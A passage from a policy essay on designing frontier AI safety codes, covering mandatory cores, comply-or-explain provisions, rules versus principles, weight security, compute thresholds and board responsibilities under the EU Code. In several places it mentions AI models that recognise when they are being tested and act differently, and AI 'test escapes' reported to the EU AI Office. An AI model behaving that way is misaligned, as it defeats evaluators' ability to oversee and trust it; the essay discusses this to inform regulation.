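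A regulator is the most plausible substitute for the shareholder. It could have a duty to read every explanation, a deadline for replying and the power to reject weak reasons. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so it could read all their explanations, whereas the FRC has to work with a sample. The provision would then become something like a core duty with a waiver. For catastrophic risks, that is probably right. Otherwise, a developer could satisfy a comply-or-explain provision by publishing a reason that nobody with any power has cause to challenge.

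### What belongs in the core

Whether a practice belongs in the core depends first on how badly outsiders could be hurt if a company left it out. Shareholders and customers have some chance to protect themselves against poor documentation or a disappointing product, but people who would die in an attack with an engineered pathogen have no contract with the developer and cannot refuse the risk.

A related test is whether one company's omission endangers others. The security of model weights is the clearest case. If one developer lets a thief copy a highly capable model, the thief can remove its safeguards, which makes every other developer's safeguards on similar models less effective. The hack of Hugging Face likewise hurt a company that had no part in OpenAI's tests. A developer that skips a slow precaution can also release its model sooner, which puts competitive pressure on careful rivals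 to skip it too.

If experts disagree about whether a method works, putting it in the mandatory core may lock every developer into the wrong one. Judging by the SaferAI scores, the core could already include fairly detailed rules on who must review a decision, but hardly any on how to calculate the risk.

Some practices are also much easier to check than others. An inspector can find out whether an outside laboratory tested a model before its release, but would struggle to tell whether a company has a healthy attitude to risk. A core duty that nobody can verify mostly burdens honest companies, because dishonest ones will claim to have met it.

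Finally, the core should not cost small firms more than it benefits the public. A requirement with a fixed cost of $2 million would take at most 0.4% of the annual revenue of a large developer under SB 53, but 10% for a start-up with $20 million in revenue. The EU Code's safety chapter (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute) lets small and medium-sized companies comply in a simplified way and may exempt them from some reporting commitments. Reducing their paperwork makes sense, but relaxing the safeguards would be harder to defend, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company makes it.

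The tests can conflict. Loss of control could do enormous harm, but experts disagree about how to measure the risk, and nobody can easily check whether a company has reduced it. Leaving it out of the core for those reasons would exempt companies from a core duty to address one of the worst dangers. Drafters would do better to choose the core's subjects by the severity of the harm, including harm that spreads through other companies. They can then use agreement, ease of checking and cost to decide how much detail to make compulsory. For loss of control, the core might require a developer to assess the risk and submit the assessment before release, and a comply-or-explain provision would name the current best assessment method.

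### One practice at three levels of force

It matters a great deal whether a code puts a practice in its mandatory core or in an optional module. Suppose the practice is to have an independent laboratory test, before release, whether a new frontier model gives serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A developer is about to release a model when it learns that a competitor will launch a similar one next week. Testing would take a month, so the developer skips it.

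If the practice is a core duty, the developer has broken the code. To make the breach visible, the code should require every developer to send the laboratory's report to the regulator two weeks before release. The regulator then notices a missing report in time to act, without relying on a whistleblower. The regulator should be able to stop or suspend the release as well as impose a fine, since a developer could decide that releasing the model is worth a fine. The duty also needs an exception for a developer that can't find a qualified laboratory, but the regulator should decide whether the exception applies.

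Under a comply-or-explain provision, the developer may go ahead without the test if it publishes its reasons. The FRC's criteria would require it to describe what it did instead, what risks remain and when it will have the test done. "A competitor was about to launch" would be an honest reason, and possibly an acceptable one if the code sets no minimum standard for reasons. Anyone can read the explanation, but nothing further happens unless a reader with some influence objects. The developer breaches the code only if it fails to explain itself or lies.

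The timing of an explanation matters more for frontier AI developers than for listed companies. Listed companies usually explain their departures from a code once a year, after the event. This does little harm, because a chair who has stayed too long can leave the next year. But a developer can't take back a model's weights once it has published them. A comply-or-explain provision on testing should therefore require the explanation some weeks before release.

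If outside testing is an optional module, a developer that hasn't adopted it doesn't have to arrange any tests and loses only the benefits that come with the module. Nobody learns of the omission unless the code's administrator keeps a public list of adopters. A developer that adopts the module and then skips the test should have to withdraw its claim to follow the module, and it may be deceiving its customers if it keeps advertising that claim.

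| | Core duty | Comply-or-explain provision | Optional module, not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must a developer that skips the test do? | Hold back the release and have the test done, or obtain an exception | Publish its reasons, its alternative and a date for the test | Nothing |
| Who learns of it? | The regulator, from the missing report | Anyone who reads the explanation | Only readers who check the list of adopters |
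| What follows? | A suspended release, a fine or both | Pressure from readers; a breach only if the explanation is missing or false | Loss of the module's benefits |

The basic testing requirement belongs in the core by the criteria above. The potential harm to outsiders is very large, and a regulator can easily check whether a test took place. The cost is modest for any company that can afford to train a frontier model. Experts agree less on how to test well, so the details should be less binding. The code could include a comply-or-explain provision for developers to give the laboratory four weeks and a version of the model without its usual refusals. A developer that offered only two weeks would have to explain why. Newer experiments, such as tests of whether a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested, could form an optional module until laboratories know how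 to interpret the results.

### Incentives for adopting modules

Developers need a reason to adopt modules that the law doesn't require. A government can give them one by buying only from developers that have adopted certain modules. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Losing such a contract would cost a developer up to 200 times SB 53's maximum fine for a violation. In the same way, Britain has required a basic cyber security certificate for some government contracts since 2014. However, a ministry that badly wants a particular model may waive its own conditions.

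Insurers could charge less, or offer more cover, to developers that adopt optional modules. They have a financial interest in finding out which precautions work, and they can refuse cover to a company that won't answer questions. But an insurer only cares about losses up to its policy limit. If a policy covers $500 million and a catastrophe costs $50 billion, the insurer pays 1% of the damage. It will price common, moderate losses much more carefully than the extreme risks that safety codes mainly address.

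Regulators can also promise lighter supervision, as the European Commission has done for signatories of the EU Code. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, has long exempted employers from routine inspections if they join its Voluntary Protection Programs and maintain good safety systems. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that OSHA had not properly measured whether the programme worked and had kept some sites in it after fatal accidents. A regulator that inspects a company less often has fewer chances to discover that the company no longer deserves lighter supervision. A safer incentive for frontier developers would be to reduce duplicate paperwork and keep inspections and access to models as they are.

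Protection from lawsuits is probably the most attractive incentive to offer developers and the riskiest for the public. Ohio passed a law in 2018 that gives businesses a defence against certain claims over data breaches if they followed a recognised cyber security framework. A developer could get similar protection for adopting a set of safety modules. But the people who would lose their right to compensation have not agreed to this, and after a catastrophe there could be very many of them. A narrower version would protect developers only from punitive damages, the extra sum that some courts award to punish bad conduct, and victims could still claim compensation. It should also apply only if the developer was actually following the module when the harm occurred.

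### How optional modules can backfire

Companies will tend to adopt the optional modules that are easiest to meet. A developer might adopt the modules on publishing research and labelling AI-generated images, leave out the one on protecting its weights, and still advertise that it has adopted "most" of the code. Companies don't always choose this way, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU Code. But the 2023 White House pledges combined easy and hard promises, and companies could show much less evidence of securing their weights than of keeping the other promises.

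The simplest remedy is to tie the benefits to the difficult modules. A government that wants better security should make security a condition of its contracts, rather than reward developers for the number of modules they adopt. The code's administrator could also publish a table showing which modules each developer has adopted and which it has declined, so that customers can see the gaps without searching for them.

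Companies may also treat the core as the most anyone can ask of them. Once a law sets a minimum, a manager who wants to spend more on safety has to explain why the company should exceed what the legislature considered sufficient. Similarly, the FRC reports that some have turned the British code into a compliance exercise, and that companies trying to declare strict compliance often produce standard language with little substance.

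Legislators can reduce this effect by announcing in advance that successful modules will move into the core. A developer that expects outside security reviews to become compulsory in two years has a good reason to start now, while it can still influence the details. But the announcement also gives companies that dislike a module a reason to keep it from succeeding, for example by not adopting it and then pointing to the low number of adopters. The decision to promote a module should therefore depend more on evidence that it reduces risk than on how many companies have adopted it.

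Courts may also turn an optional practice into a legal duty. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published code is convenient evidence of what that requires. In the 1932 American case *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugs had lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so they missed weather forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. No statute required tugs to carry radios, and most tug owners did not supply them, but the court still held the owner liable. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

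This possibility is partly good for the public because it puts pressure on developers that would otherwise ignore every module, even if the legislature never acts. But it also gives companies a reason to oppose ambitious modules while experts are drafting them, since a plaintiff could later cite any practice in the code against a company that never agreed to it. A small developer might feel obliged to adopt every module, even though they are formally optional.

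Ohio's law states that it does not set a minimum standard and does not create liability for businesses that choose not to follow a framework. A safety code for frontier AI should probably not go that far, because that would prevent a court from asking why a developer had ignored a cheap and well-known precaution. A legislature could instead let courts consider a module as evidence, but not treat failure to adopt it as proof of negligence. It could also exclude modules marked as experimental from evidence, so that researchers can propose new practices without exposing every developer to lawsuits over them.

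## Choosing between broad principles and specific rules

After drafters decide which duties to make compulsory, they must decide how precisely to word them. A principle states an aim, such as adequate security, and lets the company choose how to achieve it, while a rule specifies in advance what the company must do, such as report an incident within five days.

Most requirements lie between broad principles and specific rules. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle and "do not exceed 70 miles per hour" is a rule. "Drive slowly enough to stop within the distance you can see" is in between, because it gives the driver a test to apply but no number. A safety code could similarly require a developer to make sure its models are safe, to test them for dangerous capabilities, or to follow a published testing protocol with a set number of testers and a pass mark. Each step towards the protocol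 moves decisions from the company to whoever writes the code.

A specific duty is not necessarily more binding than a broad one. The AI Act's duty to provide "adequate" cybersecurity is very broad but carries large fines, while an optional module could be extremely detailed.

### When it is cheaper to decide in advance

The best-known economic analysis of this choice is *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) by Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, who used "standard" for what regulators usually call a principle. He argued that rules and principles differ mainly in when somebody works out what the law requires. A legislature that writes a rule does this before anyone acts. If it writes a principle, companies have to predict what it will mean for them, and a regulator or court decides later whether they were right.

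Specific rules take more work to write than broad principles, but less work to follow and enforce. A rule is usually worth the initial work if the same situation will come up many times. A principle is better for situations that are rare or differ greatly from one another, since most of the work of writing detailed rules for them would be wasted.

The choice between detailed rules and broad principles is close for frontier AI because there are so few developers. Suppose that a detailed rule on testing costs $3 million more to write than a principle, but saves the developer and the regulator a combined $200,000 each time they decide whether a model is ready for release. The rule pays for itself after 15 decisions. If ten developers each release two models a year, a rule that lasts a year covers 20 decisions and saves $1 million overall. If the tests become obsolete after six months, the rule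 covers only ten decisions and costs $1 million more than it saves.

Kaplow also counted the harm that results when people misjudge what the law requires. For frontier AI, this harm could far exceed legal costs. A clear rule helps because a company can easily find out what to do. But if the rule prescribes the wrong safeguard, every company that obeys it has the same weakness.

A principle can become more specific as regulators apply it. Once a regulator has published a decision that a certain kind of security was inadequate, other developers know not to rely on it. But with only a handful of developers, it could take years to produce enough decisions to be useful. Some decisions would also have to come before a model's release, because a ruling after a catastrophe would be too late to prevent the harm.

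### What happened to principles in finance

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) was the most prominent regulator to rely on principles. Its 11 principles for businesses included duties to act with integrity and to treat customers fairly. In the years before the financial crisis, it tried to rely more on these principles and less on its large rulebook.

Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, described the difficulties of regulating by principles in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008). Principles are supposed to let firms find their own methods, but a firm that is unsure what the regulator wants may copy its competitors out of caution. Firms won't take the principles seriously unless the regulator punishes violations, but if it punishes too readily, they will demand detailed rules to protect themselves. The approach also needs trust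 between firms and the regulator, which it is meant to help create.

The financial crisis badly damaged the reputation of principles-based regulation. Customers rushed to withdraw their money from Northern Rock in September 2007, and the FSA's review found that it had supervised the bank with too few staff and too little follow-up. In March 2009 the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2010) traces this reversal.

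The crisis did not cleanly test principles against rules, because banks had also found ways around detailed international rules on how much capital they had to hold, for instance by moving risky assets off their balance sheets. Northern Rock is better evidence that principles need supervisors with the time to ask questions and the confidence to act on the answers.

A later dispute showed the value of a principle behind the rules. British banks had sold insurance on loan repayments to many customers who could never have claimed on it. When the FSA told the banks how to handle complaints, the banks argued in court that the FSA could not use its broad principles to demand more than its detailed sales rules had. The High Court rejected this argument in 2011, and the banks eventually paid about £38 billion in compensation. Principles have since regained some favour, and in 2023 the FSA's successor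 added one that requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

### The argument for starting with principles

The most detailed application of these ideas to AI is *From Principles to Rules* by Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford. The paper recommends that policymakers begin mainly with principles, supervise companies closely, and make the requirements more specific as knowledge improves. The table lists the main strengths and weaknesses it identifies.

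| | Specific rules | Broad principles |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | Policymakers must already know what adequate conduct is | Policymakers can write them before anyone knows |
| Who has to find good methods | Policymakers, who may lack the expertise | Companies, which are more likely to have it |
| Coverage | Often too wide or too narrow | Usually fits the aim |
| Technical change | Need frequent updates | Last longer |
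| Legal certainty | Higher | Lower, with a risk of arbitrary decisions |
| New safety methods | Little reason to develop them | More reason to develop them |
| Typical failure | Box-ticking and loopholes | Doing too much or too little, depending on the company's appetite for risk |
| Enforcement | Easier to check and often cheaper | Harder to check and often more expensive |

No single level of detail suits a whole code, so Schuett and colleagues proposed choosing one for each requirement. The upper limit on how specific a requirement should be depends on whether experts understand the risk, whether they know what conduct would reduce it, how much companies need legal certainty, and whether the companies' own interests already push them towards the aim. A requirement can safely be specific if experts understand both the risk and how to reduce it.

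Policymakers must then choose whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body fills in the details. The choice depends on who has the necessary expertise, who can update the text quickly enough, and whose interests match the public's. It also depends on whether the body that delegates the work can supervise the one that does it. A regulator might hesitate to leave the details to an industry-dominated standards body, especially if the regulator could not take the task back.

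Schuett and colleagues applied these questions to nine safety practices that the British government had listed in 2023. They thought that requirements to report information about models could already be quite specific, because officials know roughly what to ask for and companies have reasons to withhold it. Rules on labelling AI-generated material and reporting ordinary software flaws could borrow from existing practice. They placed security requirements midway between broad principles and specific rules. They thought that requirements for safety frameworks, dangerous-capability tests, research on risks, prevention of misuse and checks on training data should remain fairly abstract.

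Under this approach, the law might only require developers to reduce risks to an acceptable level, but supervision would be much more demanding. Before releasing a model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough. Regulators could demand information and correct poor practices, and some might work permanently in the developers' offices. Independent evaluators would test the models and check whether companies followed their own policies.

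The recommendation rests on seven assumptions:

- Experts poorly understand the risks, which are changing fast.
- Many safety practices are still immature.
- Developers are the best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' interests differ from the public's.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.
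- Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that conflicting interests do not clearly favour either principles or rules. A company that cares too little about public safety may interpret a principle in its own favour or look for loopholes in a rule. This is one reason they wanted close oversight under either approach.

The argument for broad principles is persuasive in areas where nobody yet knows the right safeguard, but it depends on the regulator having enough staff before the principles come into force. Otherwise, companies will decide for themselves whether they comply. California already has a similar problem because SB 53 does not require any agency to judge whether a framework is good.

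Some requirements can probably be more specific now than Schuett and colleagues recommended in 2024. Companies have since published frameworks that outsiders can compare, and the SaferAI study found leading practices that other developers could copy. Policymakers should set dates for reviewing whether a specific rule should replace each principle, because companies that benefit from vague wording have little reason to propose the change.

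Regulation can become less detailed over time. Schuett and colleagues noted that American nuclear regulation began with detailed requirements, which proved burdensome and did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident, and became more principle-based from the 1990s. But the early nuclear regulators knew more than industry did because the military had developed the technology first. AI regulators start with much less knowledge than the companies they supervise.

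### Can regulators judge whether safeguards are enough?

In many fields, judging a safeguard is plausibly easier than specifying one, but this may not hold for powerful AI models because experts often disagree about what would make them safe enough. A fire inspector, by contrast, knows how many exits are enough, and can notice that a building has too few without being able to design the building.

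It is also easier to reject a safety case than to approve one, because one serious flaw is enough to reject it. If a reviewer finds no serious flaw, the case may be sound, or the reviewer may have missed something. This problem is worse with models that can recognise when they are being tested.

A review by METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, gives some idea of what capable outsiders can do. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions and shared a draft of an internal review. METR noted that the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of how well models could do AI research.

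In a later study, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and let it interview researchers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that heavy redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work.

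These reviews suggest that skilled outsiders with enough access can form their own view of a developer. They are weaker evidence that regulators could do the same. Anthropic chose to let METR in, and the second study measured the pace of development, not whether any safeguard was sufficient. A regulator has legal powers that METR lacks, but it may have fewer specialists. Legal powers also do not always secure access, as the European Commission's long wait to test Anthropic's Mythos model showed.

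The AI Office can apparently recognise an incomplete answer, as it did with the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about their test escapes. A harder and more useful test would be to give its staff realistic safety cases, some with serious flaws planted by outside experts. If the staff missed most of the flaws, the office would know that it was not yet ready to approve safeguards by judgement alone.

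Detailed rules would not necessarily solve this problem, because a regulator that cannot recognise a good safeguard will probably also struggle to prescribe one. It could instead use blunt rules that require less technical judgement, such as the limits on training compute and bans on certain capabilities that Schuett and colleagues mentioned. A compute limit would be fairly easy to check but would block some harmless models, and a ban on certain capabilities would still require good tests.

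### How the EU Code mixes styles

The EU Code's safety chapter combines very open terms with exact rules. Its most common open term is "appropriate", which the glossary reproduced by the Future of Life Institute defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. "Best practice" means the methods that providers accept as the best at any given time. "State of the art" goes further and refers to the forefront of research, governance and technology.

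These definitions let the duties change without a rewrite of the Code. When researchers develop a better way to test models, the state of the art advances and signatories have to keep up. The recitals say that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

The definition of best practice lets the companies bound by the duty help determine what counts, so a poor method could qualify if they all accepted it. The broader term "state of the art" offers some protection, because a company cannot defend an outdated method just by showing that its competitors use it too. Signatories must also record why they chose a method and give the AI Office their reasons on request.

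Incident reporting, by contrast, is governed by a specific rule. A signatory has to send an initial report within a fixed number of days of learning that its model was involved in an incident.

| Serious incident | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
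| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must report even if it only has good reason to suspect that its model caused the harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The initial report doesn't have to identify the root cause, so the company can't delay it because an investigation is unfinished.

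An official can check these deadlines with a calendar, but someone still has to judge whether a breach was "serious" and when the company learned of its model's involvement. A company that avoided investigating a suspicious event might argue that the time limit had not started to run.

The Code's approach to security combines an open aim, a minimum threat and a list of measures. Signatories must plan to keep out at least "non-state external threats", which the glossary describes as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. These attackers already have major hacking infrastructure but no access to the target. The definition makes the AI Act's "adequate" cybersecurity specific enough that an outside team could try to test it.

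A signatory that replaces a listed measure must show in its report to the AI Office how the alternative achieves the same objective. This is stricter than ordinary comply-or-explain rules, because an honest explanation is not enough if the alternative offers less protection.

The list is also a minimum, so a company that adopts everything on it must still do more if its defences do not meet its security goal. A safe harbour, by contrast, is specified conduct that a code accepts as fulfilling a broader duty, though a company may also fulfil that duty in another way. The Code uses a safe harbour for its duty to assign responsibility for risk, including board oversight.

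### Three ways to write a duty to secure model weights

The same duty to protect model weights could take any of these forms:

- As a principle: "A developer must protect the weights of its frontier models against theft by any attacker it should reasonably expect."
- As a rule: "A developer must encrypt stored weights and have two authorised employees approve every copy. No cluster of computers that holds weights may send out more than 50 gigabytes of data a day."
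- As a principle with a safe harbour: "A developer must protect the weights of its frontier models against theft by any attacker it should reasonably expect. Following the regulator's current list of controls fulfils this duty, unless the developer has reason to know that they do not protect its model. A developer may use other controls if it shows that they work at least as well. The list expires after one year."

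The wording matters most when technology changes. Suppose a model's weights take up 2,000 gigabytes. With a limit of 50 gigabytes a day, a thief inside one cluster would need 40 days to copy them, which gives the company time to notice. If a new method compresses the weights to 500 gigabytes with little loss of quality, the thief needs only ten days. A company that keeps the old limit still obeys the rule, but its security is much weaker.

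Under the principle, the developer would have to respond as soon as it should have realised that the new method made theft easier. The safe harbour has a similar effect for a developer that knows about the method. A less attentive developer might keep relying on the list, but for no more than a year unless the regulator renewed it. The expiry date matters because an outdated safe harbour gives legal protection to inadequate security.

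A company acting in bad faith could abuse either version. Under the principle, it might claim that it only expected attacks by amateurs. The regulator would then have to prove that this expectation was unreasonable, perhaps after the weights had been stolen. Specifying a minimum level of attacker to defend against, as the EU Code does, removes much of this freedom.

Under the rule, the company would look for a loophole. If the data limit slowed its research, it could divide its computers into 20 clusters, each with its own allowance. A thief who got into all of them could then copy the original 2,000 gigabytes in two days. Schuett and colleagues cited Volkswagen as an example of this behaviour. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

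A safe harbour without exceptions would be just as easy to exploit. The exception for a developer that has reason to know the list is inadequate makes exploitation riskier, since the company could lose its protection because of an internal warning or a whistleblower. The exception also makes the safe harbour less certain for honest companies. The regulator could reduce this uncertainty by promising a quick answer to any developer that reports a possible weakness in the list.

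If the regulator is short of staff, the rule is the easiest to enforce. Suppose officials need ten weeks to judge a developer's whole security system but only one to check it against a list. With ten developers, the principle takes 100 weeks of work and the rule takes ten. If eight developers use the safe harbour and two propose alternatives, checking all ten takes 28 weeks. Keeping the rule or the safe harbour's list up to date might take another 30 weeks, for a total of 40 weeks under the rule and 58 under the safe harbour.

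No version works well if the regulator cannot spare even those 30 weeks. The rule would stay in force but gradually become less useful. The safe harbour would expire, leaving all ten developers subject to the principle alone and suddenly giving the regulator far more to judge. Expiry would still be better than guaranteeing that outdated security was lawful, but a legislature should not create the list without funding its upkeep.

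A principle with a safe harbour is probably the best choice for securing model weights. National security agencies know a great deal about sophisticated attackers, as Schuett and colleagues pointed out, so they could help a regulator write a good list of safeguards. Developers would still have a reason to invent better defences. A safe harbour would be a poor choice for loss of control, because nobody yet knows enough to write a list that would deserve legal protection.

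### Compute thresholds as a rule that ages

The computing thresholds that determine which developers have extra duties are among the most specific rules in AI law. They are practical because a developer can estimate how much computing power it will use before it starts training, when it cannot yet know exactly what the model will be able to do. But Schuett and colleagues warned that computing power is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk. They saw a threshold as a first filter, after which a fuller risk assessment should decide which duties apply.

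A fixed threshold can go out of date in two ways. As computing becomes cheaper, ordinary models pass it, so the law covers companies that are no longer at the frontier. As training methods improve, developers can build leading models that stay below it. The concern with the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations has mostly been that ordinary models will pass it, since the chairs who drafted the safety chapter expected hundreds of models to do so. California's threshold of 10^26 now clearly raises the concern that leading models could stay below it.

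In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. The Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that many had used far less. Kaplan also thought that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run.

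SB 53 may still apply to Anthropic. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and one model above the threshold brings a company under the law. The statute also counts later fine-tuning, whereas 机器之心 describes Anthropic's figure as the computing power for a single training run. If Anthropic counted differently, some of its models could be closer to the threshold than they appear, or above it.

SB 53 requires a transparency report for a new frontier model, but a model below the law's threshold does not count as one. A company with duties as a frontier developer could therefore release its most capable model without being legally required to publish a report. Anthropic publishes safety information about its new models anyway, but for a model below the threshold, this would seem to be voluntary.

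European law covers more of these models. One trained with 6 × 10^25 operations would be below California's threshold but at six times the EU's, so it would be presumed to pose systemic risk under the AI Act. Anthropic has not said how many of its models fall between the two thresholds, and for some, "far less" than 10^26 could mean less than 10^25. The Commission can still designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match those of models above the threshold, but California's definition has no such alternative.

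Kaplan's figures also cover only Anthropic. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, McCandlish believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors, but he acknowledged that the company cannot see their data. Other developers' leading models may still be trained with well over 10^26 FLOPs.

McCandlish also said that relying on the threshold had left the Hugging Face incident unregulated. He may be right, but the models belonged to OpenAI, and SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident could also explain why the incident wasn't covered.

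Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish said this might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the proposal more credible. Lowering the threshold would cause fewer problems in California than it has in Europe, because SB 53's revenue test would spare small companies most of the heavier duties.

But the new threshold would also become outdated. Suppose better methods allow developers to reach the same capability each year with a third of the computing power needed the year before. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 3.3 × 10^25 next year, 1.1 × 10^25 the year after, and 3.7 × 10^24 in the third year, which is well below the EU's current threshold.

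Another option is to measure the model itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies compare pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text before later training. He wanted to use it to set shared limits on the pace of development, but a legislature could use it to decide which models to regulate.

Kaplan objected that this measure leaves out much of what later training adds. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but scored lower on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests (137 against 149). A threshold between the two losses would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one. Companies could also make their loss look worse without losing much business, because customers do not pay for it. The newsletter writer thezvi added in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity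 As Measure of Intelligence* that differences in data and in how models divide up text make loss figures hard to compare across companies.

A test of the finished model would measure more directly what the law is meant to regulate, and a company would find it harder to make the model appear weak without selling a worse product. But the result would come too late for duties that apply during training, such as protecting unreleased weights. A legislature could therefore use computing power as an early filter and let a regulator add any model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models, as EU law does.

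A rule that uses a numerical threshold should also let the regulator change the number. The Commission can amend the EU threshold without a new act of Parliament, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend a change to the legislature. Each year's delay in updating a threshold matters more if training methods are improving quickly.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests that the law cover companies according to characteristics such as their total spending on AI research, rather than how they trained a particular model. This approach might go out of date more slowly, since Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research as a whole, including experiments and the production of training data. A company could also keep one training run below 10^26 operations much more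 easily than it could hide billions of dollars of research spending. But a small company that copied or stole a powerful model might spend very little, so the regulator would still need the power to add dangerous models individually.

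## What is asked of the boards of AI companies

The EU Code's safe harbour for assigning responsibility is the most detailed text so far on what the leaders of an AI company should do about severe risks. The White House Accord covers the subject in about a sentence, and SB 53 leaves most of the subject to the companies. Directors also have duties under ordinary company law, whether or not their company has signed anything.

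### Four responsibilities in the EU Code

Under Measure 8.1, in the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, a signatory must define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company. There are four responsibilities:

- **Oversight:** supervising how the company assesses and reduces its risks.
- **Ownership:** managing the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents.
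- **Support and monitoring:** helping the people who manage the risks and keeping watch on what they do.
- **Assurance:** giving the board, or another independent body, a view on whether the company's risk management is adequate.

The company divides these responsibilities among the supervisory side of its management body, its top executives, its operational teams and any internal or external auditors. It can fit the division to its own structure or, if it wants more certainty, use the arrangement in the table, which counts as fulfilling the measure. Small and medium-sized companies, and the slightly larger ones that the EU calls small mid-caps, have a lighter version.

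| Responsibility | Who holds it under the safe harbour | Lighter version |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body | One member of the board |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, with parts of the job passed down to operational managers | None |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products | At least one executive |
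| Assurance | A chief audit executive or similar, with an internal audit team and outside help as appropriate | The board periodically reviews the company's risk management itself |

Suppose the head of product wants to release a model. She is responsible for the risk, so she has to get the safeguards ready. The chief risk officer, who is not responsible for the launch, assesses whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The head of internal audit checks whether both followed the company's framework and reports to the board committee, which can question all three.

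The chief risk officer's independence matters most here, because an executive with a launch date to meet has a reason to interpret an ambiguous test result favorably. But the rule only bars the risk officer from running research or products, so the officer can still report to someone who runs them. In most companies, the chief executive oversees risk as well as research and products.

The rule could affect OpenAI because of a reorganisation there. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), the company's safety teams have reported since July to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety. If OpenAI relied on Glaese as its monitoring executive, it would probably fall outside the safe harbour. It could name someone else, or argue that it fulfils the measure in another way.

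OpenAI had a serious reason for the merger. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the company was training models much faster and that coordinating safety work had become harder. Safety staff who work closely with researchers may also hear of problems earlier. Two months later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its alignment tests. The merger had placed Saachi Jain, the safety chief who explained that decision, under Glaese. So the merger did not prevent safety staff from holding back a model, at least while OpenAI was under heavy public scrutiny.

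Few companies had documented a separate risk executive before the Code. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 safety frameworks, and the median score for this role was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while Cohere, G42 and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning something similar without describing it in detail.

### Resources and risk culture

Measure 8.2 requires the management body to oversee whether the people responsible for managing risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A chief risk officer with two assistants and no access to the models would hold the title but lack the means to do the job. Computing power is an unusual item to include, but thorough testing of a frontier model uses the same scarce chips as training the next one, so a safety team without its own allocation has to ask the research side for time on them.

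Measure 8.3 requires a "healthy risk culture", and the Code gives the following examples of one. Leaders explain the framework to staff, and staff can challenge decisions. Employees say in anonymous surveys that they know how to raise a concern and feel comfortable doing so. Pay doesn't reward excessive risk-taking. The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and does not retaliate against anyone for giving the authorities information about systemic risks that the person reasonably believes is true.

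These are indicators, so a company need not show all of them, and an official would find it hard to prove that a culture was unhealthy. The survey is probably the most useful indicator. If the share of safety staff who felt able to object fell from 80% to 50% in a year, a board would have good reason to ask why, even if the managers' reports were all reassuring.

### The Accord's committee and SB 53

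The Accord is stricter than the EU Code in one respect: it requires an independent committee of the board itself, while the Code also accepts an independent body outside the board. But the Accord does not define independence, so a director who had invested in the company, or whose own firm was one of its large customers, might qualify as independent.

In its December statement, which CNA quotes, the White House describes the committee's first task as reviewing the company's "compliance with the Accord". This is narrower than judging whether a model is safe. A company that hired its auditor and formed its team on time could receive a good review while preparing to release a dangerous model.

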